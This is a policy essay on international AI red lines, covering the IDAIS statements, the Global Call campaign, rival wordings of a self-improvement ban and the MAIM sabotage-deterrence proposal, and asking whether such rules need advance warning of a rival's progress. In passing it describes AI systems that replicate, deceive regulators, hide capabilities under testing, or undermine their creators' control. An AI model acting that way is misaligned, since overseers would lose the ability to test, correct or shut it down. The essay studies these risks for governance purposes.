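# International AI red lines as triggers that need no advance warning

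## Why states may get no warning of a rival's AI progress

An AI red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that an agreement bans outright or a proposal would ban outright. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have asked states to adopt such lines, for example a rule that no AI system may copy or improve itself without human approval. States can write such a rule before anyone knows which country will come close to breaking it, or when. That is a large part of its appeal, because a government may learn late, or never, how fast a rival's AI is advancing. Whether a red line frees a state from needing to know this depends on what the state must know to apply the line, and intelligence services have long had terms for the different kinds of knowledge.

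### Strategic warning

Intelligence warning exists to guard a government against surprise. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) surveyed decades of writing on warning and found definitions that often contradict one another, though most authors distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a well-known handbook for analysts, defined strategic warning narrowly, as an assessment that an enemy has decided, or has probably decided, to use force. Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguished the two by how specific the danger is. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, including who will strike, where, when and how, and he counted a "menacing weapons breakthrough" as such an incident. Strategic warning concerns a change in the general level or character of a threat. It comes well before the signs of any one incident, relies largely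 on inference, and helps officials choose which of many plausible dangers to prepare for.

Davis's broader sense of strategic warning suits a contest over technology better than Grabo's. Applied to AI, it means information that reaches a government before a rival gains a dangerous advantage, and early enough to prepare. The US Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that organises military warning, already lists technological developments among the things leaders need to hear about, and requires that leaders get enough time and information to avoid a surprise or limit its effects.

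It is hard for a warning to be both early and convincing. Proctor reproduces a model from a US defence handbook in which a threat grows clearer as it approaches, while the room for decision shrinks. An analyst who warns early has weak evidence and may be raising a false alarm, but waiting for proof leaves officials with little left to decide. Even a good warning may not lead to action. On Davis's reading of the public record, US officials received and believed the warnings of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001, but did not take protective measures to match.

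### Forecast and detection

"Warning" can mean a forecast, which is an estimate of when a rival will reach a capability, or detection, which is finding out that the rival is reaching it or has reached it. A government can get one right and the other wrong. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, recall that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than US intelligence had estimated. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion they did not predict, because it is large and leaves physical traces. In 2002, US intelligence was wrong about the present instead. It judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no such programme after the invasion.

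*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, explains that the warning process does not aim to predict specific events and that analysts grade their conclusions as high, moderate or low in confidence. Scientific progress is especially hard to forecast because the obvious method is to extend the past rate, and AI has several times produced faster progress than that method would predict. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of predicting the shape into which a protein folds. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. Extending that trend would have put near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold reached it within a few years. The three authors, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, conclude that the United States has "almost no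 ability to forecast" AI breakthroughs that could harm it. They picked their examples because a jump had occurred, so the examples cannot show how often extrapolation fails. But even if such jumps are rare, a state that fears a single decisive one will not be much reassured.

### What outsiders can observe

If forecasts are unreliable, a state might hope to watch a rival's progress as it happens, but how much it can see depends on where the progress comes from. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sorts the sources of improvement into more computing power, better algorithms and better training data.

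Large concentrations of computing power have physical signs that outsiders can observe. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above even 10 megawatts at roughly 500 worldwide. Their cooling equipment sets them apart from other buildings. A specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) pointed out that analysts can follow the construction of the largest data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases.

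Researchers have learned a good deal about AI infrastructure from open sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. According to The Washington Times (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project gave the address, operating status and capacity of China's 207 AI data centres.

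A state can learn a good deal about roughly how much computing power a rival has, but its information will have gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that a data centre would be hard to find through satellite images, supplier records and inspections if it were under water or its operators kept strict secrecy. Being under water doesn't guarantee concealment, though, since the Strider report described a data centre about 30 yards down off Hainan. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* judges that the search eventually becomes intractable as they shrink.

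It learns much less about what the rival gets out of that power. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that yields much more capability from the same computing power. It needs no new building and no extra electricity, and its inventors may be able to write it down in a few pages. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that computing resources grow 4.6-fold a year while improvements in algorithms contribute a further factor of 3, for a combined 13.8-fold. On those figures an observer who counted every chip correctly, but assumed that methods stood still, would underrate a rival threefold after one year and ninefold after two. (The same arithmetic troubles proposals to limit computing power.)

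The observer can correct for the average, but cannot use it to predict which laboratory will find the next method or whether that method will be worth far more than a usual year's gain. CSIS compares this to computer chips, whose rate of improvement has been predictable for decades even though the company that would deliver it, as Intel's decline showed, has not.

Outsiders learn of a new method when its inventors publish it, and inventors may choose not to. CSIS reports that US firms had already found some of the techniques that made DeepSeek famous but had not disclosed them. A government with a strategic advantage to protect has more reason than a company to keep its methods secret. Generous and colleagues assume that other countries would do so, and warn against being reassured by a lack of announcements.

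A finished model can stay hidden in the same way. If a company has trained a model but not released it, outsiders cannot test it and may not know it exists, even if the company uses it for its own work. Even the company's own government can be in this position. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials have heard of it, and recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and legal protection for whistleblowers. A government can impose these rules on its own companies, but it must rely on spies, leaks, intercepted communications and guesswork to learn about a rival's models. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that the United States needs a technical team able to predict what unreleased models can do from research papers, code and other indirect signals.

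Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, might also emerge gradually, with no observable event to mark it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, raises this possibility while considering how the United States and China would behave as either approached AGI. It advises Washington to track inputs, such as chips, and a set of key performance thresholds.

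### The DeepSeek surprise

The United States had a mild experience of this with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, called it the first to publicly match the performance of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3 cost under $6 million, which covers chip time but not the far larger sums spent on buying chips and on earlier research. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, wrote that the Trump administration looked as unprepared as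 the investors.

Yet outsiders had foreseen much of DeepSeek's progress. CSIS judged that the gains in performance and cost followed existing trends and that someone was due to make them. The timing was not very surprising either. The Washington Times reported that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. DeepSeek had not been hiding. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that Chinese media had run admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023. DeepSeek had also described many of its methods in published papers.

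Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said afterwards that the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. US export controls had cut China off from the most advanced chips, and Langan Riekhof and Lin fault China watchers for not imagining that Chinese engineers would respond by tailoring their software to the weaker chips they had. They also say that DeepSeek's R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers because, they argue, the two groups seldom talked. What US intelligence agencies knew remains classified. The Cipher Brief infers from the surprise of senior officials in two administrations that they had received no real warning, even though some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

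Detection was also unreliable, even though anyone could download the model. In the week after the market fell, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Fist complained that Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own analysis of its models because the government had none. By April, Americans still disagreed about the size of the gap. Fist placed DeepSeek's models about eight months behind the state of the art. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) quoted an AI executive who thought the US lead was closer to three months than to the 18 that some in the industry had claimed.

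DeepSeek's progress was easy to follow because it published its methods and released its models. Governments missed it mostly because they weren't paying attention, which a better organised government could have avoided. But reading publications would not have revealed the progress of a laboratory that kept its methods and models secret.

### The four parts of a tripwire

One response is to decide beforehand what to do. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, advised senators to have plans ready for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that leaders before earlier crises could often see the underlying trends but still failed to plan for the events that followed. A tripwire goes further than a plan. It fixes both a condition and a response in advance,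 and an observed crossing of the condition sets off the response. Its four parts are the line (what must not happen), the indicator (the evidence of a crossing), the observer (whoever or whatever detects that evidence) and the response.

A smoke alarm has all four, and a hypothetical rule against autonomous replication can be compared with it. Autonomous replication means an AI system making working copies of itself without human approval and assistance.

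| Part | Smoke alarm | Rule against autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| Line | A fire in the house | An AI system copies itself without approval |
| Indicator | Smoke in the air | Copies running on computers that nobody assigned to them |
| Observer | The sensor | The company that operates the computers, or an inspector |
| Response | A siren, and people leave | The operator shuts the copies down and other states receive notice |

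A rule is warning-independent if states can adopt it, and it can take effect, without a forecast of a rival's progress. It may still need a working detector. A family can likewise install a smoke alarm without knowing when, or whether, a fire will start, but the alarm won't protect them if its battery is flat or its sensor is in the wrong room.

Davis argued that defence is possible without foreknowledge, since a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come can still buy lights, locks and an alarm. But a lock works even if nobody notices the burglar, whereas an alarm does nothing until its sensor detects him. A red line meant to trigger action is like the alarm, because states must detect a crossing before they can respond to it.

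The comparison understates one difficulty for states. A family owns its house and can put the sensor wherever it likes, but a government worried about a rival's AI needs evidence from buildings it does not control, about methods and models the rival may want to hide. The government could perhaps write the red line without knowing anything about the rival. The other three parts seem more likely to require such knowledge, and how much a red line can do without advance warning depends on which of them do.

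## The case for internationally agreed red lines

The fullest proposals for international AI red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign. Under both, each government would apply the same prohibitions to the developers on its own territory, whom it can inspect and order to stop. A state that relied on red lines would therefore need to know much less about a rival's progress, provided the rival's government enforced the prohibitions too.

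### The five lines from Beijing

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, began the dialogues in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group has met five times, according to Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement from the 2023 meeting appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley. In it, the scientists recommended red lines that would require the immediate termination of any AI system that crossed them. This proposal fixed the response in advance, as a tripwire does, but still needed a list of the conditions that would trigger it.

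In March 2024, two days of talks in Beijing produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines and leaves room for more. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part, along with the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and his successor, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

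The five differ in what would count as crossing them. A capability line forbids a system from being able to do something, whether or not it ever does it. A behaviour line forbids the act itself. (A use line, of which the Beijing list has none, restricts what people or states do with AI.)

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability |
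| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mostly capability |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability |
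| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Capability |

The red lines that prohibit a capability use the words "be able to". The weapons line doesn't, but a system breaks it by making people better at designing a weapon, and testers can try to estimate that effect before anyone builds one. The ban on power seeking is the only line that a system clearly has to act to break.

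A model crosses a capability line as soon as it could do the forbidden thing, even if it is still in a laboratory and nobody has asked it to. A government can therefore step in before any harm occurs, but someone has to test the model to detect the crossing, because there is no event to notice. A behaviour line is crossed only when the model acts. The act may leave traces, such as unexplained copies on someone's servers, but by then the disaster may already have happened.

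The red line on deception protects the other four. If a model could hide its capabilities whenever somebody tested it, a regulator could not reliably apply the others.

Some of the lines are much easier to define than others. There is no agreed test for when an AI system is "unduly" increasing its influence. An assistant that argues persuasively might count, and so might one that looks for extra computing power to finish a job its user gave it. Replication involves identifiable actions and results, which makes it a better candidate for a precise rule. This comparison comes from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay published on the OECD's AI website in support of the Global Call. The essay proposes that policymakers and experts start with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then study more cases to narrow the grey area between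 them.

Even the line on replication and improvement is less strict than it first looks. It forbids a system that can improve itself without both human approval and human assistance, so a manager's signature alone would not make such a system acceptable. But a company stays within the line if its engineers approve and help with every round of improvement, however fast the improvement is.

### Who has to prove what

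The scientists wanted governments to begin by having developers register AI models and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above a threshold of computing power or capability. Each government would then know about the most advanced AI within its borders and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. The IDAIS signatories mentioned rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proof as ways to show this.

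The burden of proof matters most when nobody understands a new model. If a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before it can act, a lack of knowledge favours the developer. Under the Beijing plan, the developer has to show that the model is safe and cannot proceed otherwise. This suits a field in which progress can come in unforeseen jumps, because a regulator can refuse a model it did not expect. But the regulator still needs to know that the model exists. If registration depends on computing power, a model that reached a dangerous capability through a new method using little of it could fall below the threshold. A threshold based on capability only helps if someone has measured the capability.

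Supporters of red lines think developers should have to prove in advance that their systems are safe, because punishing them afterwards is not enough. Fines and even prison sentences can deter some harms, but they are useless if people have irreversibly lost control of an AI system. The essay on the OECD's site compares developers with nuclear operators, who must show that a failure is extraordinarily unlikely before they switch on a plant. Regulators base that standard on what the public needs, even if operators don't yet know how to meet it.

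*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the developers of many of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, probably cannot meet such a standard. Developers can't trace why a model produces a particular output. Models learn by imitating people, who do many unsafe things. Users also search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so a low average error rate proves little. The essay concludes that developers who cannot meet the standard should start again and design safer systems.

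Taken literally, red lines with this burden of proof would keep many of the most capable models off the market until safety methods improved. Some supporters would welcome that, but a government that thought it was ruling out a handful of remote disasters might be surprised by how much it had agreed to give up. How strict the rule is in practice depends almost entirely on what regulators accept as convincing.

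The international part of the Beijing plan is weaker. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's regulations met the common standard. As worded, the plan has auditors examine regulations but does not expressly let them into another country's laboratories. The penalty is also uneven, because losing foreign customers would hurt a company that sells abroad but have little effect on a military programme or a company that kept its best model for its own research.

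### Preparing without a timetable

The third dialogue took place in Venice in September 2024 and focused on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists asked states to agree on the measures needed to prepare for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale". They used this phrase because any plan that assumed one date would have lost the support of people who expected another. Experts expected AI to match and surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and many thought this was imminent.

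Brian Tse had made the same point earlier that year at the AI summit in Seoul. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. He quoted an international scientific report's description of AI's trajectory as "remarkably uncertain". He argued that such great uncertainty, with so much at stake, calls for precaution and therefore for urgent agreement on red lines.

The Venice signatories proposed that national AI safety authorities meet in a new international body and commit to a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires. They mentioned tripwires in two lists but did not specify what would set one off or what response would follow. Their early-warning thresholds, which they described in more detail, come closer to tripwires. States would set these thresholds at levels of capability somewhat below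 a red line. A model that passed one would face closer scrutiny, and a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's "safety case" before any further training or release. A safety case is a quantitative argument, strong enough to convince other scientists, that a system's design is safe.

The Venice statement also proposed a way to fill a gap in the Beijing plan. In it, the IDAIS scientists called for research into verification methods, so that states could check the claims of developers "and potentially other states". They had in mind independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments and philanthropists would pay for the work through global funds. The scientists wrote only that such methods "may" one day let one state check another's declarations.

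### From capability to verifiable behaviour

Earlier statements from the dialogues had treated the worst risks as mostly in the future. The signatories at the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, wrote that some existing AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the statement's three demands: safety assurance from developers, research into AI that is safe by design, and commitments to "global verifiable behavioral red lines". Concordia AI's chief executive was one of the signatories.

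The focus on behaviour and verification departs from the Beijing list, which mostly concerned capability and hardly addressed how to check other states. A line that outsiders can verify is more useful to a wary government than one that only the developer can. The move to behaviour is harder to assess. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but always refuses would satisfy a behaviour line and break a capability line. The difference would matter a great deal if somebody stole the model and trained it to stop refusing.

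Supporters reply that a behaviour line need not wait for bad behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that developers must build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, even if a user tells it to, and must prove this before release. This makes a behaviour line more like a capability line, but it brings back the problem that developers may not be able to provide that proof.

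To make the idea usable for testers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework around the time of the dialogue. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and several other dangers. Concordia AI reports that researchers then assessed 18 leading models against it. Chinese and Western scientists can evidently write such lines in similar terms. This helps because two governments could hardly enforce a common prohibition if their experts meant different things by it.

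### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, the non-profit organisations the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched a campaign to get governments to act on these ideas. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms.

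The call launched with more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. It now has more than 300, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, which signed as an organisation. An employee's signature doesn't commit a company, let alone a government, but people on both sides of a commercial and geopolitical race rarely sign a demand for limits on it.

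The campaign divides its example red lines into uses and behaviours. The use lines would bar states from delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to AI, armed forces from deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and anyone from using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Other use lines concern AI that poses as a human, generates child sexual abuse material, or manipulates whole populations through superhuman persuasion. The behaviour lines cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and self-replication. They also include a "termination principle", which would prohibit any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

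The line between behaviours and uses is blurred. The campaign explains behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which is capability, and its example on cyberattacks forbids people to release dangerous agents, which is closer to a use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Global Call as built around categories of capability, though it also covers uses, and finds the same emphasis in the wider international debate. The distinction matters for a tripwire because capabilities and uses require different evidence. An inspector would examine cameras and police files to find out whether a government uses AI to watch its citizens, but would need access to a model to find out whether it could replicate itself.

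The campaign does not endorse any particular line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped its organisers recruit signatories with quite different worries, but it also means that 300 prominent people have agreed that there should be red lines without agreeing on where to draw them. None of the examples directly covers superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Segerie, who heads CeSIA and is one of the campaign's lead organisers, replied to this criticism that a line was also needed on the precursors of such a system, and that the line on self-improvement was meant to serve this purpose.

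Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries to look for common ground. They report that the same six domains came up independently every time: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, and "CBRN uplift", meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This agreement among such varied groups is encouraging, but less so because the people who convened them were campaigning on the subject.

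The count also depends on how one sorts the answers. One of the workshops took place in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, and brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on that session, lists seven domains. It combines manipulation with children's safety, and adds AI control of critical infrastructure as one domain and human rights and justice as another. The lines listed under each domain had notable support but not full consensus. People can also agree on a domain without agreeing on a line. For example, everyone can accept that loss of control is unacceptable and still disagree about whether to switch off a given system.

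The campaign envisions an eventual treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee the system. National governments would write the prohibitions into domestic law, license advanced systems, carry out safety audits and punish violations. The independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that AI systems from any company or country complied.

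The campaign calls for an operational and enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. But under its list of next steps, the most that would happen by then is a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by a group of willing ministers launching them.

### A line on self-improvement

A year after the launch, the organisers did choose a red line, on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The organisers want governments to limit RSI until developers can do it safely. They object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they ask governments to build on those limits to set a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

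They also want an independent authority with enforcement powers. Developers would have to show it that their most capable systems are safe, even those they only use internally. This would cover a company that used an unreleased model to build its successor, which proposals that apply when a model reaches the market would miss. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish the results, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. Two days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. The organisers welcomed the call.

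Supporters have restated the red line on self-improvement more often than any other, in slightly different terms each time. Experts at the Athens Roundtable discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) while running. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates wrote in the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* that no government should permit fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it.

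| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would still allow, on its wording |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Systems able to improve themselves without human approval and assistance | Improvement that people both approve and help with |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example | Systems capable of significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation | Improvement that a person has authorised, even if AI does all the work |
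| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable | Systems that update their own weights in real time | AI that designs and trains a separate successor |
| *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* | Fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and halt | Fully automated self-improvement with a monitor and an off-switch |
| AI Safety Connect | Self-improvement beyond a common threshold, until it is safe | Anything below the threshold, which governments have yet to set |

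Suppose a company lets a team of AI agents design and train its next model without help from its engineers. A manager has approved the project, and there is a working off-switch. The company has crossed the Beijing line, because the agents needed no human assistance. It has not crossed the Global Call's line or the Rome laureates' line. It probably hasn't broken the ban discussed at the Athens Roundtable either, since the agents are training a different model, not changing their own weights. Whether it has crossed the organisers' newest line depends on a number that doesn't exist yet.

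An agreement would have to settle on one wording, and the experts at the Athens Roundtable expected this to be difficult. They noted that AI already helps to train and improve other AI to varying degrees, so any threshold will look arbitrary to somebody. They also proposed thresholds at which stricter limits would apply automatically as capabilities grew. These would in effect be tripwires, but they too were "yet to be defined".

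### Why such rules need no forecast

The scientists' and campaigners' texts contain the parts of an argument that red lines can work without forecasts, though neither group sets it out in full. The first part is that a red line specifies a condition rather than a date. A rule against systems that can replicate without approval applies in the same way whether such a system appears next year or in 2040. Two governments that disagree completely about how fast AI is advancing can therefore both sign it. The Venice scientists seem to have understood this when they asked for preparation on any timescale.

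Each government then applies the rule to its own developers, using powers it already has or can give itself by law. It needs to know what is happening in their data centres, and it can find out through registration, testing and the burden of proof. If every government with advanced developers does this, nobody's AI crosses the line, and no government has to work out how close a rival has come.

This argument is especially strong for self-improvement, where forecasts are likely to be least reliable. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who briefed the country's Politburo on AI in April 2025, said in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If he is right, a government that waits for a reliable estimate before acting on self-improvement may get one too late for it to be useful.

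Supporters do use forecasts to explain the urgency. To justify the 2026 deadline, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites experts who thought that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. According to Tsinghua University, the scientists at the fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. These predictions support the deadline but are not part of the rule itself. If replication turned out to be ten years away, the prohibition would not be triggered in that time, and complying with it would take only some testing and paperwork.

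Adopting a red line too late would be a more serious error than adopting one too early. Nobody has to predict when a red line will be crossed, but it has to be in force before that happens. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing wanted working tests for every line before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing it. A government that doesn't know how much time it has therefore needs to start at once.

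### What domestic enforcement leaves open

The argument depends on every relevant government enforcing the rule, and no government can confirm that by inspecting its own companies. Suppose the United States and China both agree to ban unapproved self-improvement, and American regulators stop a project that violates the ban. Both countries are safer if China does the same, but if a Chinese laboratory continues in secret, the United States falls behind a rival and may not find out until the rival has used its advantage. Chinese officials would have the same worry about an American laboratory.

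Verification is meant to provide the assurance that each government lacks here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Assurance requires detection rather than a forecast, which is less demanding, but a rival's hidden methods and unreleased models make both harder.

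Supporters can answer that keeping some red lines is in a state's own interest. The campaign argues that rival governments still share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and an AI system that escapes its makers' control endangers the country that built it. A government convinced of this would enforce a ban on uncontrolled replication at home even if it suspected a rival of cheating, because it would gain nothing worthwhile by breaking the rule.

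This answer is strong for replication and deception but much weaker for other items on the Beijing list. A system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own is a weapon, and a state that gave one up while its rival kept one would be worse off. Self-improvement is the hardest case because it could bring both a decisive lead and a loss of control. A government that thinks it can manage the danger will focus mainly on the lead, and will want to know whether its rival thinks the same.

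Domestic enforcement is even weaker when the government itself is tempted to cross the line. States command nuclear weapons and carry out most mass surveillance, so a red line on using AI for either would require governments to police themselves. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected a similar difficulty with red lines on developers. They thought governments and AI companies would cite national security and the need to beat adversaries such as China to claim that superficial human oversight was enough. The Future Society reports that participants saw coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control.

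The campaign cites arms treaties as proof that rivals can bind themselves, and its examples also show why verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, at a time of deep mistrust, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. According to the campaign, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 went further because it set up a body to verify compliance, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But inspectors have no way to measure an AI model's capabilities that is comparable to weighing a stockpile of nerve agent.

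*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by the Chinese scholar Dong Ting, describes a choice between trust based on unproven goodwill and trust based on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly. Dong favours the mechanisms, and suggests that Chinese and American scientists work out together how to check a system without exposing its weights or a company's trade secrets. But Dong doubts that verification can remove the politics, since somebody still has to decide where the red lines go. In a statement published in September 2026, three months before their deadline, the organisers of the Global Call were still asking governments to open negotiations on the thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

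## The case for red lines backed by the threat of sabotage

A state that distrusts its rival and has no treaty with it can still threaten it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed to build restraint on such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They expected that a state would sabotage any rival project that amounted to a bid for dominance through AI. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to make such a bid. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

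The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The resemblance is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act against a project that had not yet harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

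### Why states might sabotage one another

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. With superhuman scientists and engineers, it might develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps defences that make a rival's nuclear missiles useless. Its rivals could not safely rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. Both its rivals and its allies would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.

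Sabotage also has to be feasible, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that for now it is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would slow its research.

If these premises hold, states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anybody recommends it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, also says that a regime of mutual sabotage may be the default. It cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North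 Korea's. These cases show that governments are willing to sabotage other states' weapons programmes. But North Korea still built a bomb, and the targets were a wartime enemy and two much weaker states.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting beneath their article, answered that it was both, because large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today and states ought to keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

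### The ladder and the line

The threat has several levels, called an escalation ladder in the paper. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a rival's training run, and could move up to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Physical attack is a last resort. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the saboteur whether the milder methods are enough.

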